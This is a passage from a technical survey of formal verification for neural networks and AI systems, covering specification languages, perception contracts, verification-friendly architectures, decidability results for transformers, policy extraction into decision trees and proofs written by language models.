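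Engineers shouldn't have to write the translated version themselves, because hardly anyone could tell that it concerns a car. Marabou receives two queries, one of which is to find inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625 such that 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75. Such inputs would violate the lower half of the inequality above.

Vehicle also turns the requirement into a training objective that penalises the network for violating it. Without such a tool, engineers write the requirement separately for training, the verifier and the proof assistant, and have to judge informally whether the three versions match. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that Vehicle's translations for training and for the verifier are correct, but have not proved this for its translation into Agda. Agda also accepts the verifier's result without checking it. Like many verifiers, Vehicle ignores rounding.

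Vehicle's main limitation is that it needs a requirement to translate. Daggitt and colleagues call their example a toy scenario and say the method isn't easy to apply to vision and language, which lack clear criteria for a correct answer. The crosswind proof assumes that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. If the sensor were a camera feeding a trained network, someone would have to justify that bound.

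### What specifications for learned components lack

According to the National Academies, traditional components have a written specification of their function, whereas a learned component is specified by its training data. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on the network behaving sensibly on inputs that fall between the examples, and some learning methods do this poorly. The data can also specify the wrong thing. For example, one system meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

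The report recommends that engineers at least specify how much data a component needs and how that data must vary, for example in weather or vehicle size. It finds that they lack good tools for this. They also lack a way to express many realistic changes as conditions on images. The National Academies note that a weather change often can't be described as a set of simple pixel changes, which is the form robustness verifiers need.

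Assumptions pose a similar problem. A contract may require the car to drive only in daylight and without fog, but then the car needs a way to detect fog. If the detector is another trained network, its errors can put the car in conditions the contract doesn't cover. According to the report, some assumptions also can't be checked before the system is in use, such as the assumption that the training data varied in every way that will matter.

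### Whether symbols only move the difficulty

Dividing a system like this leaves the hard part of specification unsolved. A planner may handle the symbol "pedestrian" perfectly, but when it receives that symbol still depends on a trained network, and none of the methods above defines a pedestrian. A proof about the planner can make the whole system look safer than it is.

There is some evidence that researchers often leave the link between reliable perception and safety unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) reaches this conclusion after reviewing the assumptions behind guarantees for systems that combine software with physical machinery. Assumptions about perception accompanied safety guarantees less often than expected, and appeared more regularly with guarantees about feasibility and performance.

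But moving the difficulty can still be worthwhile, because engineers then know which assumption to test and how large an error the rest of the system can tolerate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, show this with a "perception contract", which gives the set of readings that a perception network may produce for each true state of the car. The contract has two conditions:

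- **Correctness:** if every reading is in the permitted set, the car stays safe.
- **Conformance:** the network's readings really are always in that set.

Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only the contract, the controller and a model of the car, but they can only test conformance, which depends on the network and on everything that affects a camera image.

Miao and colleagues tried a version of this in a driving simulator, where a car had to follow another car and keep to its lane. They tested 54 scenarios, combining three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them bad. The car was safe in every scenario when it had perfect information, but it crashed or left its lane in all 45 bad-weather scenarios when it relied on two trained networks for perception.

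They then trained another network to estimate, from each reading, a set of states that the car might be in. The controller acted on the most dangerous state in the set. This made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe and lengthened those trips by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set, which violated the conformance condition that the set always contain it. On new test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

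This is good reason to think something has been gained, but it isn't a safety guarantee. The theorem was correct in all 45 scenarios, but its premise was false in 12 of them, and a car on a real road could not detect that.

Engineers can at least use statistics to measure how often such a premise fails. If a detector recognises the pedestrians in 69 randomly chosen test images without a miss, they can be 95% confident that its true rate for such images is at least 95.7%, the figure that the crosswalk contract requires at d = 1. A detector with a lower rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time. But to show with the same confidence that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in a million, they would need about three million images without a miss. The result also applies only to images drawn in the same way as the test images, so it may not hold in new weather or a new city.

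Another good approach is to choose requirements that tolerate errors. *VISION-SLS* (2026) presents a method that plans a robot's route and its controller together, using a bound on perception error that varies by location. In one test, the robot took a detour through an area where its perception was more accurate. In another, with a small racing car that used a laser scanner instead of a camera, the method was safe in every run, while an earlier method was safe in 93% of runs. The guarantee is strict if the error bound is valid, but the bound is estimated from data.

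Engineers can also combine the two replies. The National Academies describe classifiers that output a set of labels with a stated probability, such as 99%, of containing the true one. Engineers could design a planner to slow down whenever "pedestrian" is in the set, and prove that it does. However, the 99% is an average, so the classifier could still fail most of the time for a rare group, such as people in wheelchairs. The National Academies also find that no general method of this kind exists for more complicated predictions, such as the future paths of all nearby vehicles.

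These replies work much better for "pedestrian" than for "harmful", because it's hard to bound an error rate when people can't agree on what counts as an error. People can usually check whether a detector was wrong about a pedestrian and agree on the answer. They often disagree about whether a text is harmful, and the harm may occur months later or not at all.

### Checking that a specification says what its author meant

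A specification can be wrong even when every concept in it has an exact definition. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every number that appeared twice removed. Lahiri uses "intent formalization" to mean turning such informal requests into specifications that a computer can check. This task has become more urgent now that AI systems write more code than people can review.

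*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) explains that no algorithm can guarantee that a specification matches the user's intent, because the intent exists only informally. A specification can be too strict and reject correct results, or too weak and accept wrong ones. Given a few examples of correct results, a program can partly check for both problems by testing whether the specification accepts the examples and rejects altered versions of them.

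This check can find errors that experts miss. In one case, an AI model wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification allowed an element in the result only if it appeared in both lists, and it forbade repetitions. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it, because it didn't require the result to contain all the common elements. Replacing "only if" with "if and only if" corrected the error.

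Asking users what behavior they want also helps. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the effect is large given that users only had to answer a few yes-or-no questions.

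Another approach is to write the specification several times and compare the versions. The National Academies recommend that separate teams do this for safety requirements. It takes little work with AI models, but their versions tend to share the same errors. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked a model 30 times to specify a program that finds the last place where a list decreases, or returns −1 if there is none. Eight answers wrongly allowed −1 for every list and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the wrong specification.

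Dai and colleagues generate two small formal languages for each task, designed so that the model can't copy the structure of its answer from one to the other. The model writes the specification in both, and the system accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On the harder of two sets of programming problems, the accepted specifications that allowed all correct results rejected 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative method.

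Two equivalent versions can still share a misreading of the request. When two versions differ, this sometimes reveals that the request was ambiguous, and the user can then clarify it. So far these methods have mostly been tried on short, self-contained programs, where words like "list" and "largest" already have formal definitions. Lahiri describes larger systems as an open problem and asks what a specification would look like for a machine-learning pipeline.

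## Restricting what the network can compute

If no verifier can prove that a network meets an exact requirement, engineers can change the network. Some changes only make the proof easier to find, so a verifier still has to search each trained network for counterexamples. Others build the property into the architecture, which Chiatti and colleagues call "verified by design". Every network with that architecture has the property, whatever weights training produces, so no search is needed.

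### Training for a faster search

In 2018 Kuper and colleagues suggested that methods developed to fit networks onto small devices might also help verifiers. These methods include pruning, which removes weights, and quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. In the group's early experiments, networks with many narrow layers were also easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones.

Later that year, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, measured how much such choices help. They started with a small classifier of handwritten digits, trained to resist attacks. The verifier had an hour per image to prove that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, would not alter a correct answer. It succeeded for only 19 of 100 images.

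They then trained the network with a penalty on the total size of its weights, which pushes many of them towards zero, and deleted all weights smaller than 0.001. Each remaining weight adds a term to the equations the verifier has to solve, so deleting weights reduces its work. The verifier now proved the property for 89% of 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes each, and took 12 seconds on average. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed.

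Their second method reduces the number of undecided units, each of which gives the verifier two cases to consider. During training, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each unit's weighted sum. The unit is decided if l and u have the same sign, which makes their product positive. Xiao and colleagues therefore add this penalty for each unit:

−tanh(1 + u × l),

where tanh is a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If a unit's sum ranges from −2 to 3, the product is −6 and the penalty is almost 1. If it ranges from 1 to 3, the product is 3 and the penalty is almost −1. Training lowers the total penalty and so moves units away from zero. Simply counting the undecided units wouldn't work, because the count stays the same under tiny changes to the weights and so gives training no direction to follow.

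A mild penalty sped up verification of the digit classifiers by a further factor of 4 to 13. A stronger penalty cut the number of undecided units by 84% and made verification 65 times as fast, but it lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

A network that is easier to verify isn't necessarily more robust. On small colour photographs, with changes of up to 8/255 to each colour value, the penalty raised the share of images proven robust from 7% to 20%, but the share on which the network withstood a strong attack fell from 31% to 27%. The true share of robust images lies between these two figures, so it was between 7% and 31% without the penalty and between 20% and 27% with it. The penalty narrowed the uncertainty but may have made the network less robust.

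Larger networks are also still harder to verify. When Xiao and colleagues allowed brightness changes of up to 0.3, a larger digit classifier withstood the attack on 93% of images, slightly more than a smaller one. But the verifier found proofs for only 60% of the images it was run on with the larger network, compared with 81% with the smaller one.

### Networks made of logic gates

A more radical restriction removes arithmetic from the network. In a logic-gate network, every unit takes two bits and outputs one, using one of the 16 possible operations on two bits, such as "and" or "exactly one of the two". The connections are random and stay fixed. During training, each unit computes a weighted mixture of all 16 operations, and afterwards it keeps only one.

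*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) translates these networks directly into SAT, the general form of the 3-SAT puzzle. For example, a gate that computes c = "a and b" becomes three clauses: "a or not c", "b or not c" and "c or not a or not b". The translation is exact, so it needs no straight-line approximations and introduces no rounding errors. Programs that solve SAT problems have also improved over decades.

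They used this to prove a form of fairness in which two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, must get the same prediction. The solver receives two copies of the network and searches for such a pair with different predictions. If it finds none, the proof covers every pair that the encoding can describe, whereas the verifier NNV3's fairness proofs covered individual people in a test set.

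The requirement applies only when the network is confident enough about one of the two people. Each possible prediction has its own block of output bits, and the network chooses the prediction whose block has the most ones. Its confidence is that block's share of all the ones. Kresse and colleagues searched for the lowest confidence threshold above which a network is fair.

The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and were trained on five tables of data about people to predict outcomes such as income or credit risk. Within eight hours, the solver found the threshold for every network except most of those trained on the German credit data with more than 100 gates per layer. That table has 16 features, while the others have seven to nine. A larger output layer also slowed the solver considerably, but adding gates to the earlier layers made little difference.

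An earlier project by Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan on ordinary networks of similar accuracy produced only counterexamples and time-outs. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of logic gates, because Biswas and Rajan required every prediction to be fair, with no confidence threshold.

A threshold can also make a proof worthless if no input can reach it. Kresse and colleagues tested robustness too, by allowing each numerical feature to shift by several steps. For one of the income tasks, with shifts of four or five steps, the network was "robust" above the threshold only because no possible input produced a prediction that confident. They checked for this, as anyone who uses a conditional specification should.

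Verifying a network of logic gates can still be as hard as SAT in the worst case, because any SAT formula is a network of gates. The proofs so far cover networks with at most 900 gates. Others have trained logic-gate networks to classify images, but Kresse and colleagues leave complex image tasks to future work.

### Weights of one sign and monotone networks

Interval arithmetic failed on x − x + 1 because x appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the method doesn't cancel them. The same happens in networks with both positive and negative weights. *T4V* (Lin, Ivanov and colleagues) illustrates the error with a repeated rotation by 45 degrees, which a network layer could perform. If the possible inputs form a square, each rotation tilts it, and interval arithmetic replaces the tilted square with a larger upright one. After eight rotations the true square is back where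 it started, but the calculated one is 16 times as wide.

This can't happen if all the weights in each layer have the same sign. Lin and colleagues therefore add a penalty on negative weights during training. On handwritten digits and small photographs, this made verification considerably easier and only slightly reduced accuracy and robustness, though beyond a certain point the losses became prohibitive. Since some negative weights remain, a verifier still has to search.

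A designer can also forbid negative weights entirely. In a ReLU network without them, raising an input can never lower an output, because no weighted sum falls and a ReLU never falls when its sum rises. Such a network is monotone by construction. For example, let

y = ReLU(a + b) + 3 × ReLU(2a + b − 1),

with a and b between 0 and 1. The lowest output must occur when both inputs are 0, and the highest when both are 1. Running the network on these two inputs gives 0 and 8, and this is the exact range. The same two runs are enough for a network with a million undecided units.

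Monotonicity can also be a requirement in its own right. For example, a lender may require that a higher income never lower an applicant's credit score. If an input such as existing debt should count against the applicant, the designer can reverse its sign before it enters the network. The requirement then holds for all applicants, and retraining the network can't break it.

But few tasks are like this. A brighter pixel may count for or against "cat" depending on the rest of the picture, so a monotone network that receives raw pixels would be a poor image classifier. And when a classifier picks the highest of several monotone scores, checking two corners doesn't show which score is highest in between, because the difference between two rising scores can go up and down.

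### Layers that cannot stretch distances

Another built-in property limits how far the output can move when the input changes. A function F is L-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs x and x′,

distance between F(x) and F(x′) ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If a classifier has a known Lipschitz constant L, simple algebra gives a robustness proof for each of its answers.

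Suppose the classifier gives "cat" the highest score and "dog" the second highest, with a gap of M. Someone then changes the image by a distance d. If the cat score changes by s and the dog score by t, the output moves by at least √(s² + t²), so

√(s² + t²) ≤ L × d.

The gap shrinks by at most |s| + |t|. For a given value of s² + t², this sum is largest when both changes have the same size, and it then equals √2 × √(s² + t²). The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 × L × d. The same holds for every other label, whose score started even further behind. "Cat" stays ahead as long as

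d < M / (√2 × L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.4, it is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasise how little computation this takes, since the scores come from running the network once and the rest is a subtraction and a division.

It is hard to get a useful bound on the Lipschitz constant L. The layers' constants multiply, so if each of ten layers can double a distance, the bound for the whole network is 1,024, which makes the certified radius tiny. The network's true constant may be far smaller, but it is hard to compute. Designers therefore usually make every layer 1-Lipschitz, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz too. ReLUs already satisfy this. For the weighted sums, designers typically use orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, as rotations do.

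Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training:

- **Penalty:** training penalises any departure from orthogonality. The result is only close to orthogonal, so the strict bound is lost.
- **Formula:** training adjusts free parameters, and a formula turns them into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions the parameter could be an angle, since every angle gives a valid rotation.
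- **Restricted steps:** training starts with orthogonal matrices and makes only changes that keep them orthogonal.

The network also has to learn large gaps between its scores, because small gaps give certified radii that are correct but almost zero. The training objective therefore rewards a gap big enough for the desired radius.

For years these networks were small and did badly on large collections of images. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use restricted steps and scale the network to two billion parameters. They also replace convolution, the standard operation that computes each point of an image from its neighbours. They prove that a convolution on a single-channel image preserves all distances only if it merely shifts the image, wrapping it around at the edges, and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts part of its data by one position in each direction and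 mixes the results with orthogonal matrices.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the largest network has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, reaches 22.4% at that radius, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network. Certified accuracy kept rising as Hu and colleagues widened the layers, but on part of ImageNet, adding layers beyond 64 did not improve it further.

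LipNeXt has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest CIFAR-100 classifier in the 2026 verification competition, and it needs no verifier. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends the method to networks that label every pixel of an image and includes a training setting that trades accuracy for robustness.

The radii are small, however. On a colour image with 3,072 values, a radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 of the usual 255 steps, or every value to change by about 0.65 steps. For small photographs in ten categories, Hu and colleagues report certified accuracies of 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

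Rounding is another gap in the proof. The derivation assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer can usually store an orthogonal matrix only approximately. LipNeXt also approximates its training steps to save computation and corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the data. The remaining error is probably tiny, but a strict proof would have to bound it.

The method doesn't yet work well for the transformers behind language models. Their attention layers multiply one part of the input by another, and such products have no fixed Lipschitz constant. For example, x² changes by 1 when x goes from 0 to 1, but by 201 when x goes from 100 to 101. Researchers have replaced the product with a squared distance, but the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

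### The argument for machines that halt

Other researchers want to restrict what kind of program an AI system can be. Melo and colleagues, whose proposal to build AI from proven operations came up earlier, argue that the most important of these restrictions is that the system always halts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There is a computable "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable.
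2. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the judge would accept all its outputs.
3. Some operations always finish, including the sums and ReLUs of an ordinary network, and any finite chain of them finishes too.
4. If a program always finishes and its input has L bits, someone could run it on all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and show each output to the judge. Whether the program is aligned, in the sense that the judge accepts all its outputs, is then decidable.
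5. Loops can break this guarantee. An AI agent that keeps choosing further actions may never finish, so designers must force it to stop.

They conclude that designers should build only systems that are certain to halt.

Steps 2 and 3 are standard. Step 1 assumes that the hardest part, defining the judge, is already done. The judge is the specification, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they leave its definition to other research.

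The requirement to halt also rules out very little. A trained network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it already halts. A language model could in principle produce text forever, but its operators cap the length. Melo and colleagues make both points. Almost every deployed model therefore already meets their condition. The exceptions are agents that run without a limit, and a simple step counter is enough to make those halt.

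A system that halts can still be unsafe. For example, a program could print instructions for making a nerve agent and then halt within milliseconds. Melo and colleagues claim only that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned. They agree that halting doesn't guarantee alignment, and they note that the same construction could produce a provably misaligned system.

A system that never halts can also be proved correct. Such proofs require each step to finish, which is a much weaker condition than halting. An operating system should run until someone switches it off, and the developers of seL4 still proved their kernel correct. The proof about the car in a crosswind works for a drive of any length, because each step leaves the car in a position from which the next step is also safe. For many systems, stopping would be dangerous. A car's controller that shut down on a motorway after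 a fixed number of steps would cause accidents.

Step 4 is correct but usually impractical, because even a network that takes only small colour images has about 10<sup>7,398</sup> possible inputs. Melo and colleagues call this kind of check "decidable, though intractable" and suggest limiting systems to something like 2<sup>80</sup> steps or states. Even 2<sup>80</sup> checks would take about 38 million years at a billion checks per second.

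They therefore propose the easier alternative of running the judge on every output while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default. This is a good idea, but it doesn't depend much on the rest of the argument. The filter works for any network that answers in time, even if no one has proved anything about that network. However, it relies entirely on the judge, which checks one output at a time, so an agent could take a series of steps that are each acceptable but do harm together.

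For agents, Melo and colleagues also suggest a goal that includes a growing cost of time:

U = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that eventually exceeds every possible reward. Past that point, a system that pursued this goal would do better to stop. But whether a trained system really pursues the goal its designers wrote down is exactly the question that Melo and colleagues set out to answer, so the formula can't guarantee that the system halts. A step counter outside the network can, because it works whatever the network has learned.

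*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws the opposite lesson from the same theorems and argues that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Undecidability requires unlimited memory or unlimited inputs, which no physical machine has. But a decidable question about a large enough machine could still take millions of years to answer, making it undecidable in practice.

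### What limited precision changes for transformers

Step 4 also requires the input to have a fixed length. When inputs can be any length, transformers are a counterexample to Melo and colleagues' claim that if we can decide whether a system halts, we can also decide its other properties.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a text and give a single answer, as a spam filter does. It examines whether an algorithm can determine, for every such transformer, if any text makes it answer "yes". This question is at the core of most verification problems. For example, to prove that a filter never accepts a message with a certain flaw, a verifier must show that no such message gets a "yes". Whether such an algorithm exists depends on how precisely the transformer calculates and how long the text may be.

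| Precision of the numbers | Length of the text | Does an algorithm exist? |
|---|---|---|
| unlimited | unlimited | no |
| grows slowly with the length of the text | unlimited | no |
| unlimited or limited | at most n | yes, but probably slow in the worst case |
| fixed number of bits | unlimited | yes, but certainly slow in the worst case |

The proof for the first two rows uses a tiling puzzle. Each type of tile has rules for which tiles may lie beside and above it, and the puzzle is to fill a triangle of any size, with a given first and last tile. No algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether this is possible. Sälzer and colleagues write a filled triangle as a text, row by row, and construct a transformer that checks it. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position in the text. The third compares the tile with its neighbours, and the fourth combines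 the results. The transformer outputs "yes" if and only if the text describes a correct tiling, so an algorithm that could decide whether at least one text gets a "yes" could also decide whether a correct tiling exists.

This transformer has four layers and halts on every text. The question about it is undecidable only because there are infinitely many texts. Guaranteed halting is therefore not enough to make such questions decidable, and a designer must also limit the input or the precision.

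Limiting texts to length n helps because it makes the number of possible texts finite. The problem is NP-complete when running time is measured against n itself. It is harder when running time is measured against the number of digits in n, because a limit of a million takes only seven digits to write.

Fixing the number of bits helps because a number with b bits can take only 2<sup>b</sup> different values, so the transformer can't tell all very long texts apart. Sälzer and colleagues show that, if it answers "yes" to a very long text, some stretch of that text can be removed without changing the answer. Repeating this gives a text below a certain length that also gets a "yes", so an algorithm can find out whether any text gets a "yes" by checking only texts up to that length. But that length can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer, and the number of texts grows exponentially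 with the length.

Theorists have proved that no algorithm can verify fixed-precision transformers quickly in every case, whereas they only suspect that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) reaches a similar result for a differently defined kind of fixed-precision transformer. It shows that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text, or whether two of them always agree, can take exponential memory. This is because a small transformer can describe an extremely complicated set of texts. A finite automaton, a simple machine that is easy to analyse, may need a doubly exponential number of states to describe the same set.

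Fixed precision also reduces what a transformer can compute. To average over n words, attention must give each word a weight of 1/n. With eight bits after the binary point, the smallest positive weight is 1/256, so in a text of 1,000 words every weight rounds to zero. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with a constant number of bits can solve only problems in AC<sup>0</sup>, even if they may write a few intermediate steps. AC<sup>0</sup> is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of gates can solve. Such circuits can't determine whether a text of any length contains an odd or even number of ones.

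Engineers already restrict real transformers by storing their numbers in 16 bits or fewer and limiting the length of the text. Questions about these systems are therefore already decidable, and lowering the precision further would at best shorten the search needed to answer them.

Sälzer and colleagues' proofs of undecidability and hardness assume a form of attention that covers only the highest-scoring words. Real transformers spread their attention more smoothly, and nobody knows whether the same results hold for them. The hardness results also concern the hardest transformers to verify of each kind, so a particular trained transformer may be much easier to verify, as trained ReLU networks often are.

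## Putting readable programs in place of networks

Even a restricted network doesn't contain its rules in a form that a person could read or correct. Engineers can instead use a network only during development and deploy an ordinary program. They can train the program to imitate the network, work out the algorithm the network learned and write it as code, or have a language model write the program along with a proof.

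### Imitating a network with a decision tree

A decision tree is a simple program made of nested questions. In a ball game, the first question might be whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and each answer leads to another question or to a move. Because trees are hard to train by trial and error, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) first trains a neural network and then trains a tree to imitate it.

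The VIPER algorithm works in rounds. In the first round, the network plays and a standard method fits a tree to its moves. Then the tree plays. Its mistakes lead to positions that the network would have avoided, so VIPER records the move the network would make in each one. It adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new tree on examples drawn from the whole collection, and repeats. At the end, it keeps the best tree.

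Some positions matter much more than others. A wrong move costs nothing while the ball is far away, but loses a point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. VIPER therefore picks training examples in proportion to

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

Here V(s) is the network's expected total reward from position s, and Q(s, a) is its expected total reward if it makes move a first. The minimum is over all moves, so the weight is the expected reward lost by making the worst one. If the expected total reward is ten points and the worst move would reduce it to nine, the weight is 1. If every move leaves it at ten, the weight is 0 and the tree doesn't need to learn that position.

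Using the weights made the trees about ten times smaller. On the Atari game Pong, the smallest tree with a perfect score of 21 had 769 nodes (its questions and moves) with the weights and 7,967 without them.

Trees are easy to verify because each question compares one number with a threshold, so the inputs that follow a given path form a box. A tree with 769 nodes has only 385 boxes, whereas 300 undecided units in a network can have up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of cases. To find how far an input can change before the tree changes its move, a program calculates the distance to every box with a different move and takes the smallest. Bastani and colleagues did this for five random positions in under three seconds each. Reluplex, the verifier that checked the ACAS Xu networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of these positions on a network trained for the same game, and it hadn't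 finished the fifth after an hour.

### A tree that never loses

A robust tree can still play badly. To prove that a tree never loses, Bastani and colleagues needed an exact model of how the game responds to each move. They had none for the Atari version, so they wrote a simpler game in which a wall replaces the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes played it perfectly in tests.

The proof covers games of any length. The ball starts in the upper half of a screen 20 units high and moves at least one unit up or down per time step, so it should reach the bottom and return within 40 steps. If the ball always gets back to the upper half in that time, the same reasoning applies from there, and the tree never loses.

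A solver found a case in which the paddle failed to return the ball. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues used this case to find the faulty part of the tree, and they added one question at the top to correct it. The solver then proved in less than five seconds that the corrected tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine also solved the problem. The original network didn't make this mistake, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it made others.

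The paper's other results are weaker. A decision tree with a single question was enough to balance a pole on a cart, but the solver proved that the pole stays up only for the first ten time steps and with simplified physics. For a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 points to the network's 4,189, and the paper reports no proof about this tree.

All these trees took positions and speeds as input instead of pixels. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most proofs need a model of the environment in those terms anyway. But a robot with a camera would still need a network to get the positions from its images.

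Later work has improved on VIPER. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to several agents that act at the same time, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that trees can offer a better trade-off between size and performance than the ones VIPER finds. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that large trees aren't really readable. A person can list the conditions that led to a move but can't work through hundreds of questions in their head. Poor readability doesn't hinder a solver, but it makes a tree harder for an engineer to correct. The Pong tree was easy to repair partly because it had only 31 nodes.

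### Programs that drive a car

Trees of this kind are less suited to steering, which should change smoothly. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) used short programs in a small language designed for the task. The language's "peek" operation reads a current or earlier sensor value, such as the engine speed. The programs combine these values in formulas like those engineers write by hand for controllers. A search algorithm repeatedly changes parts of a program and keeps the changes that bring its actions closer to those of a trained network.

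In the TORCS racing simulator, the resulting programs drove more slowly than the network but more smoothly, and they coped better with unfamiliar tracks. Verma and colleagues also used a solver to prove that very small changes in the sensor readings could cause only limited changes in the car's steering and acceleration. This guarantee is similar to the Lipschitz bounds in the previous section, but it required no special architecture because the solver could work directly with the program's formulas.

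The programs' advantage on unfamiliar tracks may have had little to do with their being programs. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) reexamined this experiment and several similar ones. Networks did just as well on new tracks when they received the same few inputs as the programs and a reward that encouraged careful driving. The better argument for such programs is that solvers can prove properties of them.

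### Extracting the algorithm a network has learned

Imitation copies a network's behavior without examining how the network produces it. If the network has learned an exact algorithm, it may be possible to recover that algorithm instead. Michaud and colleagues automated this in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), with a method called MIPS.

MIPS, a method for turning trained neural networks into Python programs, starts with small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a list of numbers as memory. To add two binary numbers digit by digit, for example, such a network must remember whether to carry a one. If its memory falls into distinct clusters, some for "carry" and some for "don't carry", MIPS can replace each cluster with bits or whole numbers. It then tabulates which state follows which, searches for a short formula that reproduces the table, and writes the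 result as a Python program.

MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, then a leading language model, solved 30 of the 62 by writing the program directly, but it failed on 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS works only when the network's memory consists of separate states that correspond to bits or whole numbers, and much of what large networks do doesn't fit this pattern.

People also already knew short programs for the tasks. This made the results easy to check, but it means MIPS didn't show that anyone can extract a program for something programmers can't already do. Language models have since become so good at writing short programs that there is little reason to train a network and take it apart for tasks like these.

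### Why nobody has to trust the model

Language models make mistakes, and the code they write may look convincing even when it is wrong. But they can also write a formal proof that their code meets its specification, and a person can rely on that proof without trusting the model.

The factors 83 and 97 prove that 8,051 is not a prime number. Anyone can check this by multiplying them, whether they came from a mathematician or a random number generator. A formal proof is a longer certificate of the same kind. Each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. A proof checker tests every step and rejects the proof if the model made up one that doesn't follow.

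Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can simply try again. He also considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker. The bugs found in Lean's kernel in 2026 show that this was somewhat too optimistic. But people can run several independently written checkers, and an invalid proof would then have to exploit a bug in each.

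Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude, Anthropic's language model, in November 2026. The article says the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean and that no person has read it. Nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem is true, but people do have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, because the checkers can't tell whether these match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

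A much smaller project shows how little the person directing a proof needs to understand it. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to formalize a result from a paper about beating the stock market. Traytel, who calls himself "quite clueless" about financial mathematics, mostly encouraged Claude to keep going and occasionally suggested that it look for existing definitions. After three weeks he had a finished proof of more than 100,000 lines in the proof language Isabelle. He says he is in no position to discuss the mathematics, so someone else has to judge whether the formal theorem matches the one in the paper.

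### From benchmark problems to real software

"Vericoding" means giving a language model a formal specification and having it write both the program and the proof. A benchmark from September 2025 contains 12,504 such specifications. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The three sets of tasks differed, but part of the gap is probably because Dafny and Verus leave many proof steps to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of them. On Dafny tasks where the program already existed and only the proof was missing, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

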